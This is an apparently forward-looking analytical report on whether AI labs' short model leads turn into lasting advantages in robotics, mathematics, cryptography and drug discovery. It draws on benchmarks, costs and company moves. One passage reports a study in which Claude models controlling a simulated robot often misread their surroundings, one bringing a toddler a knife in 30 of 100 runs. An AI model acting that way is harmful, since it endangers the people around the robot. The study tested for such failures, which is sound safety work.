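The jump could also come from better spatial skill rather than from robot data. OpenAI promoted the first GPT-6 Astra partly for 3D modelling and for operating a computer, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises further gains in computer use. Both skills involve judging where things are and acting on what appears in an image, and coding benchmarks barely test these abilities.

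The labs probably didn't get these results mainly by tuning their models to well-known robot benchmarks, since GPT-6.2 Astra also came first on Artificial Analysis' humanoid test, which appeared eight days after the model did.

The cause of the jump affects how much a lead is worth. If spatial skill comes with general progress, a lab that is ahead in general-purpose models gets better robot control at little extra cost, but its followers will too a few months later. If the jump comes from robot data, the lab has to pay for that data, and a follower can't simply wait for its next general model. The follower could still train on the leader's outputs, as followers do with chatbots, if the leader sells access. A company with more robots than OpenAI could also collect better data. Google's models suggest that having a robot programme doesn't automatically help, since Google trains specialised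 Gemini Robotics models and Gemini 4 Carbon still gained little.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's position suggests that open-weight models don't yet have whatever sets the leaders apart. The lead over them could therefore be longer in robotics than in coding, though one model's rating a few weeks after the jump isn't much evidence.

### Cost, delay and the connection

On RoboDojo-RC, which uses real robots, the best language model completes one in ten of the hardest tasks. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 in tokens, mostly spent on failed attempts. At that success rate, each attempt must take around three minutes and cost around $11.50.

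Playground calculates that if the pace since September lasts another year, the best model will finish about nine in ten tasks, taking about 3 minutes and costing $12 for each. At the slower two-year pace, it would finish about a quarter. In both cases, the savings come only from fewer failures. An hour of robot control would still cost about $230 in tokens, far more than most manual workers earn in an hour, so robots would also need cheaper tokens or quicker attempts to compete with them.

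Delay is harder to deal with. Galbot's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) describes a simulated robot that walked for 30 seconds under Astra's control. This took 250 calls to the model, averaging almost 40 seconds each, so the run lasted nearly three hours. The simulation had to pause during each call, whereas a real robot would have fallen over while waiting.

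Claude Fable 5.2 seems to be much faster. DoNews reports that it produces one or two plans a second, about as fast as RT-2 in 2023. But a robot hand needs to adjust its grip 20 to 100 times a second to keep an object from slipping. In one test, a language model playing checkers with a real robot arm dropped or misplaced pieces 14 times.

Models this large also can't run on the robot itself. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that robots would probably still need a small local model in case the internet connection failed.

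Good judgement in text doesn't guarantee good judgement in a robot, either. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written questions and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing, but they often misread their surroundings when controlling the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so real rates would be lower, but few mistakes like that would be acceptable in a household robot.

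### One large model or a division of labour

Roboticists disagree about whether these limits will last. After IROS, a major robotics conference held in late September, the investor Chen Zhe described three camps. About a third of people thought that language models would eventually solve everything. The largest group expected general-purpose and specialised models to do different parts of the work. The rest thought that general-purpose models would never really master the physical world. This is one investor's impression, not a survey, and it predates the November models.

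Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams it was "totally possible" for one large model to be very good at both reasoning and movement. Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree, thinks GPT-7 might solve the problem outright next year. Unitree sells robot bodies, so Wang would gain if someone else supplied a cheap, capable model to control them. Shen, by contrast, doesn't think Astra will take over everything, because it is too slow and reacts badly to sudden changes.

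Dividing the work between general-purpose and specialised models works better in several of the autumn's tests. Galbot combined Astra with π0.5 and reached 48% success on part of RoboDojo, using 45% fewer tokens than Astra alone. On RoboColiseum, the four general-purpose models did much better than specialised ones at following instructions and judging space, but all four trailed the specialised model Paimon at tasks like opening doors and pouring. Specialised models are also improving. NVIDIA's GR00T 2 averaged 95% after only five human demonstrations of a task, though DoNews warns that this figure depends on the test conditions.

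The November gains in precision weaken the case for keeping a specialised model, since precision was one of the main reasons for having one. Speed is a stronger reason, but a specialised model may not be needed for that either. When Zhang and colleagues asked Astra to play a simulated piano with two robot hands, it wrote a program that sent the hands new commands 20 times a second, then improved the program by trial and error. If language models can write good enough controllers in advance, ordinary code could handle the fast part of the work. It is much less certain whether such code can handle a slipping plate or a crumpled shirt.

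A model could speed up robotics without controlling a robot itself. Williams expects roboticists to use Astra to build simulated environments and generate training data for smaller models. But any robotics company can buy that help, so a lab would have to keep its best model private to benefit much more than its customers do.

A division of labour does not necessarily tie a robot maker to one lab either. Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at NVIDIA, said that Fan's team put Astra into its existing system on the day the model came out, and that results on the team's benchmarks rose to about 99% overnight. By mid-October, Fan rated Claude Opus 5.5 slightly above Astra and considered Claude Sonnet 5.5 better value.

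## Judging whether better control leads to a lasting position in robotics

Fan's team at NVIDIA could presumably replace Astra as quickly as it adopted it, so a lab that only rents out the best controller will keep little of its advantage once a rival matches that controller. To keep more, the lab needs a reliable robot body, customers who use it, data from that use, and falling costs that bring in more customers. A model lead of a few months helps much more with some of these than with others.

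### Building or borrowing a body

OpenAI plans to build its own humanoid robot. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, expects an impressive demonstration in 2027 but thinks robots will take several more years to reach the streets, according to IT之家's *OpenAI将研发人形机器人，奥尔特曼称核心是打造“大脑”* (2026). Altman considers the robot's "brain" far more important than its appearance. He also thinks it is harder to create than the body, according to Parvez's *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot* (2026).

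No current model lead will last three years. In recent years, the typical leading model has held first place on the capability index for about seven weeks. If that continues, around 20 models will lead the index over the next three years. For the humanoid, whether OpenAI is ahead when the robot goes on sale matters much more than whether it is ahead now.

OpenAI's hiring suggests that it also takes the robot's body seriously. It lists 23 robot-related vacancies, several of them to design actuators, the motorised units that move a robot's joints. The *Technical Program Manager, Actuators* would take these units from first goals to "production readiness", which includes dealing with suppliers and parts that take a long time to arrive. The *Electrical Engineer, Actuator test infrastructure* would build equipment to test the actuators' torque, heat and durability.

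A better model can help design an actuator but can't do much to shorten its durability tests. Running an actuator for 5,000 hours without a pause takes about 30 weeks. Engineers can get answers sooner by testing many actuators at once or straining them harder, but they still need some time to learn how the parts wear out.

Tesla has worked on its Optimus humanoid for years and knows how to mass-produce cars. Even so, Elon Musk has described Optimus as Tesla's hardest product to scale, because its parts and supply chain are largely new, according to Humanoid.guide's *OpenAI confirms it will build its own humanoid robot*. OpenAI has no car factories to learn from and hasn't disclosed who will assemble its robot.

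A lab can save time by supplying the AI for another company's robot, but the partner may leave. OpenAI agreed in 2024 to develop models with the humanoid-robot start-up Figure, but its strength in general-purpose models wasn't enough to keep Figure as a partner. The partnership ended in February 2025, when Figure said it would develop its own AI (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*).

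Some robot makers agree with Altman about the brain. The Business Times' *China's robot makers have mastered the moves* (2026) quotes Gao Yang, co-founder of the Chinese start-up Spirit AI, calling the brain "the weakest link". Dermot McGrath, a technology consultant in Shanghai, says competition is pushing down hardware prices, so manufacturers expect to profit from the brain instead.

But good controllers may not stay scarce just because they are hard to make. Several labs can already supply one within weeks of one another, so competition could push down the price of controllers as well. Customers would then get most of the benefit, and suppliers would have to earn their profit from reliability, service and knowledge of particular workplaces.

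### Working reliably for a customer

Google DeepMind appears to be ahead of the other labs at this step. The Financial Times regards it as the leader in AI for robots, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek、Kimi同时出手，国产AI下一个大动作来了* (2026). On 10 November, DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a specialised model that runs Apptronik's humanoid robot, Apollo 2, in a trial on a Mercedes-Benz production line. The robot succeeded 96% of the time at picking up car parts and packing them into boxes, according to 易玉琴's *梁文锋、闫俊杰、杨植麟，集体盯上机器人* (2026).

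That is a much better sign than a simulated score, but 96% may not be enough. If the robot handles a part every 30 seconds and the success rate applies to each part, it would fail about five times an hour, and someone would have to stay nearby. At 99.9%, it would fail about once every eight hours, and one person could look after many robots.

Raising the success rate from 96% to 99.9% means multiplying the odds of success by about 42. If those odds grew as fast as the best model's odds in Playground's ratings, this would take more than two years at the longer-run pace, or six months at the pace since September. At either pace, a lab three months ahead would get there three months earlier. It could use that time to start trials that rivals couldn't yet offer, but few manufacturers would finish a trial and equip a factory before rivals caught up.

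The other leading companies have different parts of what they need:

- **Tesla** develops both the body and the controller and has its own factories in which to try them. Its difficulty is producing the robot in quantity.
- **Figure** also develops both. 宋 (2026), in *OpenAI撤销机器人团队*, reports that it plans to use up to 100,000 GPUs from the cloud company Nscale to train its models. The size of that plan suggests that Figure doesn't expect to get an adequate brain just by renting a general-purpose model.
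- **Physical Intelligence** develops controllers for other companies' robots. It looks more exposed than Tesla or Figure, since general-purpose models now outscore π0 and π0.5 on several tests. 易玉琴 expects start-ups with data and a model, but no hardware, workplaces or customers of their own, to face the most pressure.

OpenAI may not have to wait as long for customers. The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots* reports that Altman wants robots to help specialists build infrastructure first and become personal helpers much later. If OpenAI used the robots on its own building projects, it wouldn't have to persuade another company to take the risk. But a building site is harder for a robot than a production line because it changes every day.

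### What robot data is worth

Robots at work can collect data that rivals lack. MIT roboticist Russ Tedrake has pointed out that companies on factory floors gather data about each site that general datasets can't reproduce (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*). For example, a robot might learn how a particular plastic tray sticks to the one below it. That knowledge could make the robot hard to replace in that factory, but it would be of little use in a factory with different trays. Such data therefore protects a company's position with each customer separately, and the first company to put robots in a building gets the data.

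Recordings that help everywhere would be more valuable, and OpenAI has paid people to make them. Its robot data laboratory in San Francisco had about 100 collectors working in three shifts by January 2026. OpenAI was planning a second site, according to 凤凰网's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026).

If each collector records six hours a day on 250 days a year, the laboratory produces 150,000 hours of data a year. A company with 1,000 robots, each working 2,000 hours a year, would record that much in about four weeks. Counting hours overstates the company's advantage, because a person deliberately showing a robot new tasks usually produces more useful data than a robot repeating the same task. The company would also need its customers' permission to reuse the recordings. Still, a laboratory can't protect a lead in the quantity of data once a rival has a large fleet at work.

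Labs have been trying to reduce their need for robot data since before ChatGPT. In 2019, OpenAI showed a robot hand, trained in simulation, turning the faces of a Rubik's cube. 宋 explains that the researchers kept changing the simulated friction and the weight of objects so that the hand would cope with conditions it hadn't met. The hand made mistakes, but it could keep going when the researchers put a glove on it or tied some of its fingers together. Simulation didn't solve the whole problem, though. OpenAI closed the team in 2020, and its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba later gave the shortage of robot data as one reason.

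Video is another possible substitute. At the start of 2026, OpenAI's researchers thought the best route to capable robots was to build on video models such as Sora, which must represent some of how objects move to produce realistic scenes. By November, the company had decided it could use general-purpose models for robotics directly. It broke up its stand-alone robotics team, moving the researchers into its main research group and the hardware engineers into its product organisation.

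OpenAI told Shao that this would speed up its robotics work. It was also under pressure to cut costs after a reported operating loss of $10.9 billion in one quarter, so the change isn't purely a technical judgement. Still, OpenAI changed its mind within a year about which kind of model to build robot control on. A company that spends years collecting data for one kind of model risks finding that the next kind needs much less of it, or a different sort.

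There is already some sign of this. Williams describes how an OpenAI employee, Thijs Simonian, connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm with paintbrushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. After five rounds, the painting was remarkably good. Simonian presumably chose a task that would look good, and small errors that would ruin a car part matter little in a painting. But a company can't charge much for data that trains robots to do what a general-purpose model can already do.

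The value of the rest depends on how fast robots improve with more data. If each doubling of the data cut failures by 20%, a company with ten times as much data as its rival would fail about half as often, say 2.4% of the time instead of 5%. Its odds of success would be only about twice its rival's. If odds of success rose at the longer-run pace of Playground's ratings, better models could make up for a tenfold shortage of data in about five months.

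The 20% is an example, and the true figure probably differs between tasks. NVIDIA's GR00T 2 did well after only five demonstrations, which suggests that extra demonstrations of the same simple task soon stop helping. Rare events, such as a torn box or a child running in front of the robot, may need far more data. A lab can check how much its own data helps by training the same controller on half of it. If the robots fail only slightly more often with that controller, the other half of the data gives the lab little advantage.

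### A lead in software against a lead in production

China has the largest obvious advantage in making robot bodies. Its manufacturers built more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, and 凤凰网 reports that officials expect more than 100,000 for the full year. The German Marshall Fund's *The AI Race Enters the Physical World* judges that the United States leads in language models, but that China is ahead in building the base for AI that acts in the physical world. MERICS also says China's large and varied manufacturing base gives it an advantage in industrial robotics.

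On the earlier learning curve, going from 40,000 robots to 100,000 would make them about a quarter cheaper. Counting the robots built before 2026 makes the drop somewhat smaller. The forecast also implies that output will be about 50% higher in the second half of the year than in the first. If two firms grew steadily at that rate, the one that started production six months earlier would have 12% lower costs.

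A frontier lab that built its own robot would start well behind. If an established maker had produced 10,000 humanoids and the lab 1,000, the lab's robots would cost about twice as much to make if neither company learned from the other. If each learned half as much from the other's robots as from its own, for example through shared suppliers, the lab's would cost only about 20% more. To close the gap through production alone within six months, the lab would have to double its cumulative output about every eight weeks, even if the established maker stopped production.

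Better software could still win customers, because the price of the robot is only part of the cost of using it. In the harsher case, suppose the lab's robot costs $60,000, the established maker's costs $30,000, and each works for 6,000 hours. Suppose also that a supervisor earning $30 an hour can watch ten of the lab's robots but only two of the established maker's.

| Cost per hour of work | Lab's robot | Established maker's robot | Established maker's robot once its software catches up |
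|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | $10 | $5 | $5 |
| Supervision | $3 | $15 | $3 |
| Total | $13 | $20 | $8 |

In this example, the lab's better software more than makes up for its expensive hardware, but only for the six months the software lead lasts. After that, the established maker is $5 an hour cheaper. The lab could best use the six months to sell enough robots to bring its own costs down, or to sign supply contracts with companies that already make cheap robots.

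The table leaves out the cost of running the model. Playground's figures imply a cost of about $230 an hour for current language models, which would far exceed all the other costs. A lab therefore has to make its controller cheaper to run, as well as more reliable, before its lead can bring in many customers. A rival with a slightly worse controller that ran cheaply on the robot itself might win even during those six months.

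### Open models and new rivals

Robot makers can already get control models from companies other than the frontier labs. They can download and adapt Physical Intelligence's π0.5, and some Chinese developers of specialised models are already competitive. On 3 June 2026, Spirit AI announced that its Spirit v1.6 had come first on RoboArena, a test of how well general robot controllers perform in the real world. Feng (2026), in *China just beat Nvidia on a global robotics ranking*, reports that the model scored 1,924, compared with 1,881 for a version of NVIDIA's Cosmos 3.

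NVIDIA, which helped develop the test, had launched Cosmos 3 only two days earlier. If the scores work like Playground's ratings, Spirit v1.6 would beat the NVIDIA model about 56% of the time. That lead is small, but it is strong evidence that companies other than the largest American ones can build a good controller. The result came three months before GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show that Spirit AI could match the general-purpose models released since.

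These developers are also raising more money. Chinese companies working on AI for robots raised 93.5 billion yuan ($14.1 billion) in the first half of 2026, five times as much as a year earlier, according to The Business Times. The money came from 322 deals averaging about $44 million. No single start-up can match OpenAI's spending with that amount, but a customer needs only one of them to produce a good substitute.

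Chinese developers of general-purpose models are now starting to work on robotics too. In December, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot were hiring researchers to work on AI for robots. InternetUA's summary of that report, *Китайські компанії DeepSeek і Moonshot розробляють фізичний ШІ для роботів* (2026), adds that Moonshot and Zhipu already have small teams. DeepSeek wants people who understand robot data, model training and robot control, according to Global Times' *Giving AI models bodies* (2026). MiniMax is also hiring, but its job advertisement describes research mostly in digital environments.

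The Chinese companies look further behind in robotics than in coding, because they are mostly still hiring and investing, while the American labs have already tested their models on robots or in factories. But their general-purpose models may provide much of the skill they need, as GPT-6 Astra did for OpenAI. DeepSeek and Moonshot also have a record of publishing their models' weights. If they published the weights of a model that controlled robots well, the price of using such a model could fall close to the cost of running it.

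DeepSeek has also begun to secure access to robot bodies. It invested about $21 million in the robot maker Unitree's August IPO and agreed to hold the shares for 36 months. Each company will favour the other as a supplier, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek invests 140.8 million yuan in Unitree's Shanghai IPO*. 易玉琴 writes that Unitree will choose DeepSeek for work on large models when the terms are otherwise equal.

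That condition makes the agreement useful when a frontier lab has lost its lead, which is the situation that matters for durable advantage. Unitree can still choose a frontier lab while that lab has a better model, but once DeepSeek's model is as good, DeepSeek should get the work. DeepSeek spent only $21 million on this position and didn't need to be ahead in robot control to get it. A frontier lab could make similar agreements while it is still ahead.

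In October, DeepSeek was also reported to be backing two start-ups that develop robot intelligence, Winverse AI and Grid Robotics. It can therefore learn from outside teams while building its own, and it relies less on any one team succeeding. But a minority stake doesn't necessarily give it the right to use a start-up's data or to stop the start-up from working with a rival.

### Signs that a lead is lasting

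A lab's announcements will reveal less about its position than what its customers do after a trial. The following would be good evidence that a temporary lead was turning into something more:

- Customers order again at full price. A company may buy its first few robots out of curiosity, but it is unlikely to buy 500 more unless the first ones were useful.
- The cost of each completed task falls below what the customer paid before. The figure should include supervision, repairs, failed attempts and the cost of running the model.
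- The robots work for more hours between failures, in buildings that the developer doesn't control and without its engineers standing by.
- Data from one customer's robots makes other customers' robots better, and the developer's contracts let it use the data this way.
- Customers try a rival's equally good model and decide to stay. This comes closest to a direct test of durable advantage.

Staged demonstrations are much weaker evidence. When the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, visited China in February, Xi Jinping greeted him with humanoids that danced and sparred in sync. The German Marshall Fund points out that such a scripted performance reveals little about how ready the robots are for work. The same caution will apply to OpenAI's demonstration in 2027, unless the robot does unfamiliar jobs for hours and OpenAI publishes its failure rate.

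Announced orders can mislead as well. The buyer may be able to cancel, delivery may take years, and some buyers have invested in the seller or hope to sell it something in return. Production figures can also mislead, because some of the robots may go to showrooms or research laboratories. Share prices can move on even weaker evidence. MiniMax's shares rose by almost 30% at one point during a day's trading after its new M4 model won praise for 3D modelling, though 凤凰网 notes that this is not the same as being able to direct a robot through a complicated job.

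## Judging the advantage in mathematics, algorithms and cryptography

A lab can find and check a mathematical result in weeks, because the work needs no factory, customer or clinical trial. A lead of a few months is therefore long enough to produce many results. Keeping an advantage from them is harder, since anyone can use a theorem once it is public.

### What one model produced in October

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, with solutions or partial progress on 372 open problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI estimates in *Sharing AI progress in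 mathematics* that the average result used as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems, or about 234, and solved special cases of another 27%. Ninety of the results concern problems that AI models ranked among the 500 most important in mathematics. One of them is about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Mathematicians had never excluded zeros from a strip of fixed width inside the region where zeros could lie. The model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8.

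### How long checking takes

In October, 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. By November the share was about 45%, according to the Xena Project, which promotes Lean among mathematicians. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. For the zeta result this is easy, because the statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition.

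Writing a proof in Lean can take more work than finding the argument. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep earlier result that nobody had yet formalised. AI models can now do much of this work. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes how a model that solved ten open problems in August later wrote a Lean proof for each.

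Attacks on cryptography can be even easier to check. In July, Anthropic found an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that anyone can run the code against a weakened version of HAWK and see whether it recovers the keys. A small speedup is harder to confirm when the attack still takes too long for anyone to run to the end.

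Mistakes also came to light quickly. OpenAI withdrew three of the October manuscripts the day after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One contained a sign error, and the other two depended on it. Leech and colleagues count 14 more proofs that needed repairs, which they consider normal for frontier mathematics.

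### How much of the pool a short lead takes

Applying the pool formula for a lead of *L* months, 1 − e^(−λ*L*), to the October release requires assuming that the 4,000 problems are the whole pool, that the work took a month, and that a problem the model failed to solve in one month is just as likely to be solved in the next. Manuscripts dated from 18 September to 7 October make a month plausible.

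The model made progress on 372 of 4,000 problems, or 9.3%, which gives a monthly rate λ of 0.098. Counting only the 234 full solutions gives 0.060. The formula then gives these shares:

| Lead over the next lab | Share with some progress | Share fully solved |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 5% | 3% |
| Three months | 25% | 17% |
| Six months | 44% | 30% |

The last assumption is probably wrong, though. If failed attempts took three hours each, like the successful ones, all 4,000 would take 12,000 hours, and a lab running 1,000 attempts at once would finish in 12 hours. After that, another month with the same model might add little.

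On this view, each new model makes a batch of problems solvable, and the first lab to have the model can solve nearly all of them in days. A two-week lead would then be almost as good as a six-month lead. This view is probably only partly right, because extra effort does solve some harder problems. OpenAI says the zeta result didn't come from its standard procedure, so it presumably took far more than three hours. Even so, the one to three months that usually separate the top labs look like plenty of time to be first in mathematics.

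### Whether the pool ever empties

Each discovery can also open new problems, in which case there is no fixed pool of discoveries to take. The October release already shows signs of this. Four other manuscripts in it cite the zeta result, and Leech and colleagues found outside follow-up work within days. Another manuscript uses two more new results from the release to prove that no algorithm can decide, for every equation built from whole numbers, additions and multiplications, whether it has a solution in fractions. Three weeks later, OpenAI published further results in mathematics and physics (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*).

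A growing pool helps the leader most while the leader keeps its results private. Its model can use one theorem to prove the next, and outsiders can't start on the second problem until they have the first theorem. But if nobody outside has checked the early results, an error in one can spread to every result that depends on it, as the sign error did.

Rivals can start on the new problems the day the lab publishes. The lab will solve them first only if its model is still better. So an endless supply of problems makes staying ahead more valuable, but it gives the lab no extra advantage once the lead has gone.

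### Whether the faster algorithms save anything

Some of the October results are algorithms, which could in principle save money directly. The best-known one speeds up the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal, such as a sound recording, into its component frequencies. For a signal with *n* samples, the obvious method takes about *n*² steps, while the fast Fourier transform, which engineers have used since the 1960s, takes about *n* log *n*.

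Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, gives the running time of OpenAI's new algorithm as roughly

*n* × (log *n*)^0.9999999999999,

For a billion samples, the old method takes about 30 billion steps, and the new one would save far less than one step if both had the same constant factor. The release also includes a method for multiplying whole numbers with a similarly tiny improvement. Both new methods broke a barrier that had stood for decades, but Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results.

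OpenAI's next Fourier result was much larger. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) covers its 24 November proof that the transform needs about *n* × √(log *n*) operations, and no fewer, in a standard model of computation that allows only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers. For a billion samples, log *n* is about 30 and its square root about 5.5, so the new method would need about a fifth as many operations as the FFT if the constant factors were equal. They may be far from equal. If the new method's constant were ten times larger, it would take about twice as long at that size. The operation count also leaves out the time spent moving numbers in and out of memory.

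If the method did become practical, phone makers, hospitals with MRI scanners and rival labs could all use it, and OpenAI would gain no more than they would. To gain a cost advantage, OpenAI would have had to keep the algorithm secret.

A lab may also owe its results partly to methods that rivals can use. An elliptic curve is an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2, and its rank measures how plentiful its solutions in fractions are. Between August and November, AI-assisted searches raised the record from a rank of at least 29 to at least 32. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) reports that these searches relied on a technique the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Anyone with enough computing power and some expertise can use it, so having the best private model probably matters less for these records than it did for the October proofs.

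### What a published theorem leaves its discoverer

Patents give little protection here. Courts and patent offices generally do not allow patents on mathematical results themselves, although an inventor can sometimes patent a technical use of one. MIT, for example, held an American patent on the RSA encryption method from 1983 to 2000. A lab that wants such a patent has to identify the use and file in time, and most of the October results have no known use.

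Training data looks more promising. For many of the October problems, OpenAI has a computer-checked proof, which is an excellent training signal because the answer is known to be right. It also has records of the model's searches, including thousands of failed attempts. It published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, and Leech and colleagues note that only those ten have published prompts. Marcus (2026) objects in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that outsiders know nothing about the model's architecture or training.

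But a rival with an equally good model could rebuild this data cheaply. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost $100 to $1,000. If the failures cost as much as the successes, repeating all 4,000 attempts would cost between $400,000 and $4 million. The ten August results were about as cheap, averaging $200 each in tokens. Judged by what a rival would have to spend to replace them, the records have little lasting value, though they could help OpenAI train its next model sooner.

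Reputation might last longer. Being first to prove a famous theorem could attract researchers and persuade a drug company to talk to the lab, but this benefit is hard to measure. The publicity was also mixed. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the October release, though Aaronson rejects its argument.

A lab might also understand its own results better than others do for a while. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz spent much of her career on the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard even to solve approximately. OpenAI's model proved it, and Moshkovitz found the paper "impossible to read" without AI help. But she got that help from Astra, which any customer can buy and which pieced together the claims she wanted from different parts of the paper. If the public models available at the time can explain a lab's private results, the lab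 won't be the only one that understands them for long.

### When two labs arrive together

The value of being first also depends on how soon somebody else would have got there. The best-documented coincidence so far concerns the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, explains the hypothesis with a puzzle about a row of switches and a list of rules. Each rule names a position for each of three switches and is satisfied if at least one of them is in its named position. The puzzle is to determine whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule.

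Each extra switch doubles the number of settings. Some methods are faster than trying every setting, but the time they take still grows exponentially with the number of switches. The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is the conjecture that no method can avoid this growth.

OpenAI and Anthropic both announced on 26 October that their models had refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* (Самойлова, 2026) reports that they reached the result independently. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) dates the core discovery to 16 October and adds that Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only for puzzles with more than 10^10000 variables. The observable universe has around 10^80 atoms, so a puzzle that large could not be written down.

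When two labs solve a problem on the same date, they share much of the credit. Such timing also fits badly with the simplest version of the pool model. If each lab had a 9.3% chance a month of solving a given problem, the second would follow the first by more than seven months half the time. The timing makes more sense if problems become solvable when models reach a certain level and the top labs reach that level at about the same time.

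However, a tie on one problem can be misleading. With hundreds of problems solved in a few months, two labs were likely to solve the same one. A lab that hears a rival is close may also rush out its own announcement, and researchers who heard even a rumour that ETH was false would know where to look. Nor does the tie show that Anthropic could have matched OpenAI's other October results.

OpenAI did little to keep the ETH result to itself. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that OpenAI's manuscript and Lean code are already public. OpenAI asked Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, to lead the effort to understand, check and release the result, and Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. 许 reports that OpenAI neither paid them nor asked them to sign confidentiality agreements, and that Impagliazzo called the first version completely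 unreadable. The team plans a fully readable proof and an in-person meeting in 2027, so people may still be working through the argument after several more models have taken the lead.

### Results that are worth more as secrets

A lab can keep more of the value of a result if it doesn't publish. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) issued a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found them separately in recent months while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and are withholding their methods and the exact dates. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer American standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

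Anthropic had treated its July findings differently, publishing the attack on HAWK and a better attack on weakened versions of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Anthropic therefore lost little by publishing them and earned some credit. A weakness in cryptography that people rely on is worth much more to an attacker, so keeping it secret matters.

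The labs can't collect most of that value, though. They could hardly sell the findings to criminals or a hostile government, and they have already told their own government. They did get an early warning, and both labs are moving their systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, several years sooner than planned. They may also have earned some goodwill in Washington. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets, so a trader would have paid well for advance notice. A lab that traded on the findings would probably lose trust worth far more than its profit.

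How long such a secret lasts depends on how many others are looking. If *k* other groups each have a chance μ of finding the same thing in a given month, the secret survives for *t* months with probability

e^(−*k*μ*t*).

If two other groups each have a 5% monthly chance of matching it, the advantage has a 55% chance of lasting six months. With five groups, the chance falls to 22%. These numbers are only illustrations, and the joint statement is little help in choosing better ones. The two labs found weaknesses separately but haven't said whether they found the same ones or how far apart the discoveries were.

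Announcing the discoveries probably shortens the time they stay secret, because every capable lab now knows that models can find weaknesses of this kind. Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards to stop their own models from helping with new attacks, but they can't add them to other developers' models. On private benchmarks, which include research-level mathematics, the best open-weight models trail by eight to ten months. If the labs made their discoveries this autumn, someone with an open-weight model might be able to repeat them by summer 2027. By then the two labs should have moved their own systems, but many slower organisations will still be exposed.

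A lab could also keep secret an algorithm that cuts its own computing costs, without posing the same danger to the public. If the lab spends $10 billion a year on computing, a method that saves 5% gives it an advantage of $500 million a year for as long as nobody else has the method. Rivals with equally good models could find it too, but without an announcement they might not know to look, and customers would see only lower prices or better models. The advantage could therefore outlast the model lead that produced it, at least until an engineer who knew the method took a job elsewhere.

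## Judging the advantage in drug discovery and laboratory science

A new drug takes a decade or more to reach patients, which is far longer than any AI lab has stayed ahead. But a company can patent a new molecule and stop rivals from selling it for years. A lab might therefore need its lead only long enough to find the molecule, test it a little and file the application.

### From a target to an approved drug

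Researchers start by choosing a target, usually a protein involved in a disease. They look for a molecule that acts on it, improve that molecule, and test it in cells and animals. Human trials follow in three phases. Phase 1 mainly checks safety in a small group, Phase 2 gives the first real evidence of whether the drug works, and Phase 3 tests it in hundreds or thousands of patients.

The trial and review figures below come from the American trade group BIO, which studied drugs in development between 2011 and 2020. The range for work before trials is rougher.

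| Step | Typical time | Share that passes | What AI does so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a target and molecule, animal tests | 3 to 6 years | Varies widely | Cuts some design work to weeks, but animal tests still take months |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 52% | Speeds up planning and paperwork |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 29% | Helps to plan trials and estimate their chances, with unproven benefit |
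| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 58% | Speeds up documents, but not the wait to see how patients do |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | 91% | Drafts parts of the application |

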